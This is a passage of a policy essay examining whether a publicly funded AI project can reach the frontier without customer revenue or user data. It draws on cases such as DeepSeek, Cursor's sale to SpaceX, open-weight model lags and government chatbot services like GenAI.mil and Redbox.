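It's very hard to say how much of the improvement came from Cursor's users. SpaceXAI also trained Grok 4.6 for longer, with more model-generated data, better engineering material and an improved optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters). Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes the same changes and doesn't mention user data. Grok 4.5 is also a poor baseline because SpaceXAI trained it alongside Cursor and may already have used some of that data.

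The pattern of gains doesn't establish how much Cursor's data helped, either. Grok gained 3 points on CursorBench, whose tasks most resemble that data, and 10 on professional work in banking, consulting and law. If the data had caused most of the improvement, the largest gain might be expected on CursorBench, but a point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on another. Training the same model twice with the same recipe, once with Cursor's data and once without, would show the data's effect, but SpaceXAI has not published such a comparison.

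The price is better evidence of what SpaceX believed. SpaceX chose to spend $60 billion on a company with users, when the same money could have bought 18 months of compute at the rate Anthropic was spending in late 2026. The price is more like an upper limit on what SpaceX thought the data was worth, because it also got Cursor's staff, its paying customers and a place to sell Grok. Cursor, which already had users, named access to SpaceX's chips as what it would gain when it announced the sale (Cursor, 2026).

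A government with a large data centre and no users would be in roughly the position SpaceX was in before the deal. It might not need to buy a whole company, though. Hagiu points out that buying data is usually easier than acquiring users, unless the incumbent's data is unique, which he thinks is rare.

### Anthropic asks for its users' chats

Anthropic has also shown that it wants data from users. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (August 2025) announced that the company would train models on people's chats and coding sessions if they allowed it. The switch in the permission pop-up was already on, so Anthropic would use their data unless they turned it off. If people agreed, the company would keep their data for five years instead of the usual 30 days.

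The terms covered free accounts and individual subscriptions, but not customers on commercial terms, including businesses, governments, schools and anyone who used Claude through its programming interface (API).

Anthropic said that training on users' chats would help it detect misuse and improve Claude's coding, analysis and reasoning. It must have expected some benefit, because the change was bound to annoy some customers of a company that had marketed itself partly on caution. The decision is therefore good evidence that ordinary chats are useful. But Anthropic was already a frontier lab when it made the change, and the change excluded its business customers' data. This is some evidence that a developer can reach the frontier without training on most of its users' chats.

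### Claude's small share of consumers

Anthropic has competed with OpenAI despite having far fewer consumer users, which is evidence against the idea that having more consumers strongly reinforces a company's lead. Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues report in *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* that about 2.5 million people a day used Claude's mobile app in December 2025, around 0.5% of the market, while ChatGPT had more than 390 million, or about 78.5%. Eight months later, Claude Opus 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests in the table for which both have an exact score. SpaceXAI, which had no reason to favor Anthropic, published those scores.

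ChatGPT's lead doesn't seem to have kept reinforcing itself either. Its share of daily users fell from 89% to about 79% between May 2023 and December 2025, although its number of users more than tripled. Cohen and colleagues looked at 15 major launches across six assistants and found that the market's total daily users grew around every launch, by an average of about 14%. A launch by one company mostly didn't seem to take users from the others. They warn that this is only a correlation, and a young market has plenty of new users to attract. The advantage of having users may reinforce itself more strongly once new users are scarcer.

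However, Claude is weak evidence that a developer can manage without users. Cohen and colleagues counted only mobile apps, and much of Claude's use comes from programmers and businesses that reach it in other ways. Its case better supports the conclusion that a lab doesn't need the most consumers if it has enough demanding users who do valuable work.

Those users also pay well. Claude's mobile users each brought in 7.6 cents a day, more than three times as much as ChatGPT's. The revenue part of the loop therefore looks considerably stronger than the feedback part. A better coding model quickly wins business from companies that pay by usage, and the lab can spend the proceeds on compute, which it can always use more of. A public project could get plenty of feedback from a modest number of users and still fall behind because those users paid it nothing.

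### How many users are enough

For information, the question is whether a project needs the most users or only enough of them. Hagiu and Wright allow for an S-shaped learning curve, in which data is worth almost nothing below some minimum, then quickly becomes valuable, and finally adds little. Once a rival reaches that last stage, extra users no longer help it. At Cliqz, results for popular queries seemed to level off in this way, but results for rare queries did not.

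Frontier labs haven't published such a curve for their models, so any threshold is a guess. It depends a lot on what the developer wants to learn, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, a developer needs about three times as many requests as the average gap between faults. A fault that occurs once in a million requests therefore takes 3 million requests to find. If each user sends five requests a day, as in the thought experiment about Project U:

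- 20,000 users would probably reveal a one-in-a-million fault within a month.
- 100,000 users would supply a million requests for each of three versions of a model, as in Meta's live test, in six days.
- 2 million users would probably reveal a one-in-100-million fault within a month.

Tencent's autocomplete needed only about 10,000 daily users. Even the largest number in the list is below Claude's 2.5 million mobile users and is about half a percent of ChatGPT's. A project could reach any of these figures without leading the market, although 2 million regular users would be a remarkable success for most government software.

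The calculation is optimistic because the users may not be varied enough to trigger the fault, and it may go unrecognised if they do. Twenty thousand tax officials, for example, would mostly find faults in answers about tax.

The number of users a public project needs may also grow. Hagiu and Wright point out that for some products the last fraction of a percent of accuracy is worth more than all the accuracy before it. A driver-assistance system that is right 99% of the time is still dangerous, so the company whose cars have driven the most miles keeps a real advantage. A chatbot that drafts emails can make occasional mistakes because its user reads the drafts. An AI agent that works for days without supervision is more like the driver-assistance system, and a public project that wanted to build one would need many more users, or much better ways of finding rare failures without them.

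## Developers that came near the frontier with little revenue

A few developers have built strong models while selling almost nothing. Their results count against the claim that a project barred from selling must fall behind, but how much depends on how close they came to the frontier and who paid for them.

### How many months behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days for each major open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. The gap runs from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well on the same index to the day the open model's weights came out. I will call a model near the frontier if that gap was six months or less.

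| Model | Weights released | Days behind at release | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 | Meta's advertising |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 | a Chinese hedge fund |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 | investors and customers |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 | investors and customers |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 | Amazon's other businesses |

The gap keeps growing until the developer releases a better model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind. Raschka points out that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true gaps are probably longer.

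Other estimates of the gap range from four to ten months. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by four months on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably more accurate.

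"Little revenue" is harder to define. If it means that sales don't cover the cost of training, OpenAI qualified in 2025, but its sales persuaded investors to pay. A fair test needs a developer whose backers weren't relying on its sales. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, doesn't meet that condition. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company's next model costs as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

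Meta and Amazon are more like a government funder, since they can pay for models that earn nothing. But they also have enormous numbers of users and decades of experience running services. SpaceX lacked these advantages when Grok was trailing, before the Cursor deal. That leaves DeepSeek as the only developer in the table that might be comparable to a public project.

### DeepSeek and its hedge fund

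Liang Wenfeng set up DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. High-Flyer had already bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, mostly for trading research. DeepSeek took no outside investment for almost three years.

DeepSeek came near the frontier before it had many users to learn from. According to SemiAnalysis, its V3 model, from December 2024, scored 94.1 on a composite of four tests, while GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier, scored 95.5. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and its app reached the top of Apple's American download chart a week later.

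DeepSeek's revenue was about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*. That implies revenue of around $7 million in 2025. DeepSeek spent about 1.2 billion yuan on chips and rented servers that year, and 11 billion in the first seven months of 2026, according to 张, in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*. Revenue was about 4% of that spending in both periods.

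In dollars, the 2025 figure is about $180 million, or 1% of what Microsoft billed OpenAI that year. The 2026 figure is $1.6 billion, about a sixth of Anthropic's monthly compute spending. If a lab's spending grows fourfold a year, a developer that spends a sixth as much is 16 months behind it in spending. But CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro only about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026.

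Eight months exceeds both the limit I set and the 130 days for R1. The two figures come from different tests, so the difference between them isn't evidence of a trend. DeepSeek also had to work around American export controls on advanced chips, which are unrelated to its revenue and would not apply to a European or American public project.

DeepSeek followed V4 Pro in September with V4.1-Flash, a cheaper model with 552 billion parameters. The company's benchmarks put it ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Early outside tests suggested that it was better value but not clearly more capable, according to Franzen (2026) in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*.

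Since June 2026, DeepSeek has been a less clear test of whether a developer can come near the frontier with little revenue. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first outside round, including about 20 billion from Liang himself. The Information's *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reports that its annualised revenue had reached $1 billion by September. At that rate, DeepSeek brings in more in one month than it did in the first seven months of the year.

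Even so, $1 billion a year would cover only about a third of DeepSeek's infrastructure spending at its 2026 pace. Liang told investors that raising revenue was not a priority and that more than 70% of the company's computing power went to training, according to 张, in *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资*. Yet DeepSeek, despite having a rich and patient founder, sought investors, raised its prices and began preparing to list its shares. Its hedge-fund money was enough to get near the frontier in 2025, when a year's infrastructure cost $180 million, but the bill rose ninefold in the next seven months.

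### Investors and donors who paid in advance

OpenAI reached the same point in 2019. It began as a non-profit in 2015, and its backers announced $1 billion in pledges, but it later said it had received only about $130 million in donations. By 2017 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for compute.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later. OpenAI published GPT-3, then the most capable language model, in May 2020 and opened its first commercial service the following month.

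OpenAI led the field before it had customers. It built GPT-2 with donations and GPT-3 with money from an investor that expected sales later. Donations were enough while a leading model cost at most a few million dollars to train, but they couldn't cover the models a hundred times larger that OpenAI wanted to make, and no government was offering to fund them.

Safe Superintelligence has gone further in doing without customers. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in 2024 with two colleagues and said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before then. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion and was valued at $32 billion, though investors had little besides the founders' reputations to judge it by.

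Safe Superintelligence's fundraising shows that investors will accept evidence other than revenue. But the company has no public model to test, so its fundraising doesn't show that a lab can reach the frontier this way. Sutskever has argued that $3 billion pays for more research than it might seem, because rivals spend so much on serving customers and on product staff. He is right about those expenses, but even without the cost of serving customers, OpenAI's research compute from Microsoft cost $10.59 billion in 2025 alone. That is three and a half times everything Safe Superintelligence had raised.

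### What governments and charities have built

The United Arab Emirates produced the best early model built with public money. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body funded by the Abu Dhabi government, released Falcon 180B. It trained the model on 3.5 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 chips. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, Falcon scored slightly higher than GPT-3.5 and well below GPT-4.

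By Raschka's rule, Falcon was about six months behind, because the first closed OpenAI model to beat it was GPT-4, from March 2023. If Falcon had scored a point lower, GPT-3.5 would have matched it and the lag would have been more than nine months. Either way, a government without an AI business got fairly close to the frontier once, but it didn't stay there. The institute's next Falcon models were much smaller, with 11 billion parameters in 2024 and at most 34 billion in 2025.

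A state-funded university in Abu Dhabi then took a narrower approach with K2 Think, a reasoning model released in September 2025 and built on one of Alibaba's open models. The university reported a score of 90.8% on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, close to the best closed models of spring 2025. Researchers at ETH Zurich objected that some of the test problems had appeared in the training data and that the comparisons with other models were unfair. In January 2026 the university released K2 Think V2, built on its own 70-billion-parameter model.

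Apertus is closer to what many people mean by a public model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes it as the Swiss national model, which a public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its weights, data and code. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre published it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The larger version did about as well on general tests as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was then more than 13 months old. The largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind the frontier at release, so Apertus was at least 15 months behind.

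It is tempting to blame this on money, but the main training run was not especially small. The computation needed to train a model is roughly

6 × parameters used for each token × number of training tokens.

Training Apertus took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, using all 70 billion of its parameters for each of 15 trillion tokens. Training DeepSeek's V3 took 3.3 × 10^24, using 37 billion parameters for each of 14.8 trillion tokens. Apertus was a much weaker model than V3, although it came out nine months later and took nearly twice as much computation.

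Some of the difference comes from the Swiss team's decisions to exclude websites that had asked AI developers not to use them, even if they had asked only recently, and to cover more than 1,000 languages. Some probably comes from experience, since V3 was the latest in a series of models from a company that did little else. Neither explanation has much to do with customers. A public project with generous funding could still fail because too few of its staff had built such models before.

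The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014, builds the OLMo models and publishes their data, code and intermediate versions. Olmo 3, from November 2025, has 32 billion parameters. Its reasoning version performed almost as well as a seven-month-old Alibaba model of the same size, after training on about a sixth as much text. The whole training process took roughly 56 days on 1,024 chips, which would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour.

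Olmo 3's performance is impressive for the price, but Alibaba's model was itself well short of the frontier, and Olmo 3 was probably about a year behind the leading labs. A larger attempt is unlikely on this budget. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the institute $152 million over five years. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was spending that much on compute every day and a half.

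None of these public and charitable efforts had a budget like DeepSeek's in 2026, let alone Anthropic's, so none tests the argument at full scale. Their small budgets produced models a year or more behind the frontier, with Falcon as the exception.

### How they catch up cheaply

Developers with little money save a lot by using published research. Labs and universities have published most of the basic methods for training language models, and DeepSeek has published many of its own in unusual detail. A newcomer can start from these methods without paying for the experiments that led to them.

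They also get more from each chip. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million. That figure leaves out staff, earlier experiments and the chips' purchase price, so it is not the full price of reaching the frontier, though people often quote it that way. DeepSeek's infrastructure bill for the following year was more than 30 times as large.

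V4.1-Flash is designed to make rereading long documents cheap. According to Franzen, DeepSeek charges a fiftieth as much for text the model has recently processed as for new text. This saves money when an AI agent rereads the same program hundreds of times.

Distillation saves even more. The stronger model, called the teacher, writes responses to many requests. The developer then trains the weaker student to reduce

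loss = −Σ log(probability the student gives to the teacher's next token),

summed over all the tokens in the teacher's responses. If the teacher writes out how it solved a problem, the student learns the steps as well as the answer. A developer that has the teacher's weights can go further and match the probability the teacher gave to every possible token, but a customer of a closed lab usually sees only the text.

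DeepSeek tested how much a model gains from training on examples from a stronger one. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on examples from R1, and another by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. The copy trained on R1's examples scored 72.6% on the 2024 mathematics competition, and the other scored 47.0%.

American labs say that Chinese developers have trained on their models' outputs without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect responses from Claude. It attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic may have missed some, but 150,000 exchanges are too few to explain most of DeepSeek's progress. DeepSeek had used about 800,000 examples just to transfer R1's skills to small models.

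A public project could hardly open thousands of fake accounts, and commercial labs generally forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. It could train on the outputs of DeepSeek's models, since their licence allows it. But a model trained this way seldom performs much better than the one it learned from, so the project would be following DeepSeek, which is itself following another developer.

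Low-budget developers have also concentrated on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers without user feedback. This explains some of their good benchmark scores and is a reason to expect their models to be weaker at work that is harder to check.

### Following and leading

All of these methods except cheaper use of hardware depend partly on someone else having gone first. A sceptic could therefore argue that the evidence above shows only that a developer can catch up without revenue, and that leading might still require it.

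Leading costs more than following because the leader also pays for the attempts that fail. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to improve a model, each costs $100 million to try, and only one works. A lab that tries them in random order will spend $550 million on average to find it, while a follower that reads about the result spends $100 million.

R1 is a good example of following another developer's lead. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available model that reasoned at length before answering. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later. OpenAI hadn't published its method, so DeepSeek had to work out its own, but it knew that the idea worked, which made it much safer to spend money on.

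Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the OLMo models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he suggests that closed labs may pull further ahead by training directly on user feedback.

Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can complete is doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models, and that closed models can currently handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. I doubt they will hold, because a follower's progress tends to slow as it runs out of things to copy, but on these figures the gap doesn't appear to be growing every year.

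Developers with little revenue can also invent new methods. In 2024 DeepSeek introduced a way to compress the information a model keeps about earlier text, cutting the memory this information takes up by 93% compared with its previous model. Other developers have since adopted the method. But most of DeepSeek's best-known inventions make models cheaper, and other developers were first to show what the models could do.

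OpenAI led without revenue in 2019 and 2020. The sceptic's best reply is that leading was cheap then, which seems right to me. Every developer that has held the lead since has had large revenue or a very rich parent company. This suggests that leading requires money more than sales, so a government might still manage it if it were willing to pay for the failed experiments too, though none has tried.

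How much it matters that these developers were following leading labs depends on the project's goal. If a government wants its own model and can accept being six months or a year behind, following is enough, and DeepSeek did it for a small fraction of a leading lab's budget. If the government wants to lead so that it can slow down and work on safety, these cases give little evidence that it could. If everyone else were banned from frontier training, the project would have no one to follow and would have to pay for every failure itself.

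### An open model still needs someone to run it

Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, argue that publishing the weights isn't enough for a public project that can't sell its model. Unlike an ordinary program, a large AI model is expensive to run, and it also needs software that turns it into something people can use. Some public funding exists for training, but very little for inference. Without public funding for inference, they argue, open models remain out of reach for most people.

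In May 2025, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B reportedly had 6 million downloads a month on the main site for sharing models. That was about 200 times as many as the 29,000 for OLMo 2 7B, a model of similar size from the non-profit Allen Institute. But this is weak evidence about inference, since people who download either model have to run it themselves. Pythia, an older set of models from another non-profit, had 900,000 downloads. Publicity, habit and quality could explain much of the difference.

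The general point still seems right, and Apertus is an example. Most people can't run its 70-billion-parameter model at home. At its launch, the public could try it through a non-profit service that relied on donated computing power. Tan helps to run that service, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but he also knows better than most how hard it is to pay for one.

If a model is good enough, other companies will run it at their own expense and charge for it. Krywko says this is part of why open weights appealed to Moonshot, which didn't have enough chips to meet demand itself. As with licensing, though, those companies would hold the usage data, and Tan and colleagues warn that it ends up scattered among many hosts.

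A public project could instead run a free service, as DeepSeek does with its chatbot, which has no advertising and earns nothing. DeepSeek's accounts give a rough idea of the cost. 张 gives a gross margin of 82.9% on the models DeepSeek sells to developers and 44.6% for the whole company. Since almost all the revenue comes from those developers, the difference in margins amounts to about 180 million yuan ($27 million) over seven months, and the free chatbot probably accounts for most of it.

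The real cost may be much higher, depending on how DeepSeek divides its computing bill. But DeepSeek uses less than 30% of its computing power for inference of any kind, so the cost would be at most about $500 million over the same period. A government that could afford to train a model near the frontier could also afford to let people use it for free, as long as its rules banned only selling access.

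## Government, scientific and internal use in place of customers

A free public service would give a project most of what a lab gets from customers, except revenue. Some governments won't want to run one, and a project like MAGIC couldn't, because its computers would stay off the internet. A project without a public service would have to learn from officials, soldiers, scientists and its own staff. Governments already have quite a lot of experience with such users, though nearly all of it is with commercial models.

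### Officials on rented models

The largest official service is GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened to soldiers, civilian staff and contractors in December 2025. It began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. By September, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used it, and about 500,000 used it nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026).

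Pentagon officials have given other figures that are hard to reconcile with these. In June the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day (DefenseScoop, 2026). But GenAI.mil had processed just over 57 million prompts by late May, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That averages about 350,000 a day, so use would have had to more than quadruple in three weeks for 1.5 million people to send even one prompt each day. The figure in the headline of Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, is higher than the total another official gave that same week. Half a million regular users is the safest figure, though it is also only one official's estimate.

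The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys and manages shared services for the US government, runs USAi, a platform that offers civilian agencies chat, coding help and document summaries. GSA launched it in 2025 at no cost to agencies but will start charging them in fiscal 2027, according to MeriTalk (2026). Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, has found a wide gap between heavy and light users and wants agencies to pay for what they use. This is sensible budgeting, but GSA might learn less from the platform as a result. Whitman says GSA made access free partly to find out what a chatbot is worth to agencies, and people whose office pays for every request have less reason to try unusual ones.

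The national laboratories have fewer potential users, but their staff ask harder questions. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put a reasoning model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for scientists there and at two other nuclear weapons laboratories. That July, Lawrence Livermore gave about 10,000 staff access to Anthropic's Claude. The Genesis Mission should bring in more researchers, although it is short of money.

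The British government built a suite of AI tools called Humphrey. Its general assistant, Redbox, let officials summarise and redraft documents with GPT, Claude or Gemini. *Building better government*, a web page by Redbox's developers, reports that the tool reached more than 6,000 users, who held 150,000 chats. It gives a total of 1.3 million messages, which is fewer than ChatGPT handles in a minute.

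### Who learns from the conversations

Almost none of this use trains a model. Data on GenAI.mil stays inside the government's systems and does not train OpenAI's public or commercial models, according to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). Google Cloud (2025) makes a similar promise about its public models. The White House budget office's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) requires civilian agencies' contracts to permanently bar suppliers from training publicly or commercially available AI on non-public agency data, unless the agency explicitly consents.

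One good reason for such rules is that a model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them to strangers. Agencies might consent more readily to another part of government using their data than to a company doing so. But if a public project then released its model to the public, a draft contract or a personnel complaint could leak just as easily. Training a separate version that only officials can use would be safer. The promises from Google and OpenAI appear to allow this, since they cover only public or commercial models, though neither company has announced such a version for the Pentagon.

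Governments also discard much of the information. Under GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*, each agency controls its own logs, which the system deletes after a limited time, and GSA's central team does not manage them. If the same fault appeared once in each of ten agencies, each agency might therefore treat it as an isolated error. Britain's science department, DSIT, kept Redbox data for 30 days and did not let even administrators see it. Redbox's developers reviewed users' star ratings each month, but DSIT describes the tool's purpose as giving access to models, not improving them.

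The most promising arrangement is the one GSA uses for its own staff. According to its privacy assessment, GSA (2026), the agency keeps raw conversations for 30 days, then retains redacted ones for analytics and "product improvement purposes". The suppliers still may not train on government data. A public project that owned the model could try to negotiate with agencies for the right to train on their data, but it would have to persuade them one by one.

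### Half a million soldiers against ChatGPT

GenAI.mil has enough users to provide useful feedback. Its 500,000 regular users are about a fifth of the number who used Claude's mobile app each day in December 2025, and far more than the 10,000 behind Tencent's autocomplete.

Pentagon users prompt it less often than consumers prompt ChatGPT, though. The 57 million prompts came from 1.3 million people, an average of 44 each over five and a half months, or about two a week. In the summer of 2025, by OpenAI's figures, around 700 million weekly ChatGPT users sent some 2.5 billion prompts a day, or about 25 a week each. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Pentagon, because many of its users had only just joined, and ChatGPT's figure leaves out people who tried it once and gave up.

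The table shows how long each service would have to run for a 95% chance that a rare fault appears at least once. The second row assumes that the 500,000 regular users now each send five requests a day. The third assumes that developers can study only a tenth of those requests because of secrecy and confidentiality rules. Both assumptions are guesses, since the Pentagon has published neither figure.

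| | Requests a day | One-in-a-million fault | One-in-100-million fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil, average to May 2026 | 350,000 | 9 days | 2.3 years |
| GenAI.mil, 500,000 regular users | 2.5 million | 1.2 days | 4 months |
| The same, with a tenth usable | 250,000 | 12 days | 3.3 years |
| ChatGPT, mid-2025 | 2.5 billion | 2 minutes | 3 hours |

Even with a tenth of the data, a public project could find one-in-a-million faults quickly enough to fix them before the next version, but it would have much more trouble with rarer ones. That tenth is also unlikely to be a random sample, because the most consequential work is often the most secret. The Pentagon plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks, which will probably lead officials to use AI more while letting developers see less of that use.

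The narrow range of tasks is a bigger limitation than the number of users. OpenAI's list of uses for GenAI.mil includes summarising policy, drafting procurement documents, and producing internal reports and compliance checklists. By contrast, OpenAI reports that more than 70% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans were unrelated to work by mid-2025.

Governments could widen the range of problems users bring to a public model by including more of their employees. American federal, state and local governments employ more than 20 million people, many of them teachers, nurses and police officers. If one in six used the model nearly every day, as at the Pentagon, more than 3 million people would be using it, and they would bring many problems that office workers never have.

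A shortage of chips might stop a public project from replacing customers with government users before a shortage of people did. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said of computing power in September, "We don't have the capacity." Stanley wants the department to match the size of its models to their tasks to reduce the cost of inference. A public project that offered its model to every teacher and nurse would have to take chips away from research, and would have no revenue to buy more.

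### Why the in-house tools closed

Officials won't necessarily use a public project's model just because they work for the same government. Before GenAI.mil, about 80,000 people at the Pentagon used generative AI, partly through what one official called "homebrew" models from the Air Force's research laboratory and elsewhere. That number grew more than twentyfold once the department offered commercial models. Better models probably explain some of the growth, but Michael also said that staff had not known where to go for AI or what the rules allowed. With the same publicity and clear rules, the homebrew models might have attracted many more users.

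Redbox closed in 2025, when departments could buy Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini instead. Three other Humphrey tools closed, including Parlex, which searches parliamentary debates, and a chatbot for Citizens Advice staff. The minister Ian Murray wrote to a parliamentary committee that "more modern, widely available platforms" had overtaken several of the pilots (Global Government Forum, *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul*, 2026). He wanted the pilots' developers to work on public services such as housing and education.

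These closures are weaker evidence than they appear, because Redbox was deliberately a thin layer over other companies' models and had little left to offer once those companies sold officials a similar product directly. A government with a good model of its own would be in a stronger position. Still, the case suggests that officials are much like other customers and would stop using a public model a year behind the frontier unless the government made them use it.

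Britain's trade department kept its version by making it narrower. Over two years of work with users, it replaced the blank chat box with tools for particular jobs, such as checking documents before they go to ministers and gathering company information from internal databases (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026, *From Redbox to DBT Assist*). The department therefore learned from a fairly small group of users what its officials wanted. But it can't learn what else they would like help with from their use of a tool that only checks ministerial papers.

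Running tools like these also gives a team some practice in running a service. The Redbox team typically released a new version more than once a week. But it didn't have to operate the models, which a public project would also need to learn to do.

### Work that a computer can mark

For the training signal, a project has a good substitute for users. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a computer marks the model's attempts at a problem, for example by running a program's tests or a proof checker. DeepSeek's method, which it used for R1, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

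advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice, scoring 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training strengthens the steps that led to the two successes and weakens the rest. If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The developer therefore needs a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time.

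A government has many potential training problems with checkable answers. National laboratories own detailed simulations that can score a proposed material or reactor part without human judgment. Some administrative work also produces answers that a model can be checked against. Central government in Britain receives around 23 million responses to consultation questions a year, and sorting them by hand takes roughly 75,000 working days. The Humphrey tool Consult, which survived the closures, now does some of this sorting, and its developers have evaluated it against human analysts. Consultations that officials have already sorted could also serve as training problems if the rules on government data allowed it.

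A computer can grade only what someone has managed to specify. For example, it can check that a benefits letter states the right amount, but not whether a worried person would understand it.

### Experts and imitation users

Paid experts can cover some of the work that a computer can't check. They often write a marking scheme for each task, which another AI model then applies to thousands of responses. For its HealthBench test in 2025, OpenAI had 262 doctors write nearly 49,000 marking criteria for 5,000 health conversations. If an expert charged $100 an hour and spent two hours on each task, 100,000 tasks would cost $20 million, which any serious public project could afford. Governments already employ many experts, and lending a tax inspector to the project for a month might cost less than hiring one.

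Experts have the same limits as Project N's paid testers, however, and they tend to describe their tasks too well.

A developer can instead have one AI model play the user while another answers, producing millions of long conversations at low cost, including confused requests and changes of mind. But as Jackson and colleagues point out, a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and any model of that person introduces errors. A simulated user that describes what it wants as fully as a public coding test does would poorly represent a real programmer.

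An imitation user may also share the tastes of the model it is testing and so accept the same mistakes. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A developer can reduce this problem by building imitation users from records of real ones, but a project without users has few such records and would have to rely on public collections, many of them from older chatbots.

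Jackson and colleagues also expect that as AI agents take on longer jobs, users will give feedback less often but their judgement will be clearer, because they will be assessing a finished piece of work. This helps a small project somewhat, since a few thousand officials who each judge one completed job a day could provide a useful signal, whereas a few thousand thumbs-up ratings provide very little. Training on a group's work also fits the model to that group, so a project that learned from officials would produce a model especially good at official work.

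### A lab as its own customer

An AI project's staff can use its model to write code, run experiments and read papers. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models. A public project could collect the same kind of data from its own staff, without customers, and use the differences in success rates to decide where to train next.

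The rise from 23% to 46% is harder to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. By October they had seven more months' experience of what the agents were good at, so some of the improvement may have come from picking more suitable tasks, though that probably doesn't explain the whole doubling.

Internal use is expensive, too. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, 1,000 researchers would use $600 million worth a year, about half the starting funding of the European Future AI Initiative's laboratory. A project running its own model would pay less than list price, but it would still need a lot of chips for its researchers before serving any officials or members of the public.

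Epoch AI's test shows how much a small organisation can learn from its own work. Epoch gave six recent models tasks that its employees do and graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard it expects of employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The grading also showed a large gap between two models that roughly tie on Epoch's index of public benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the employee standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

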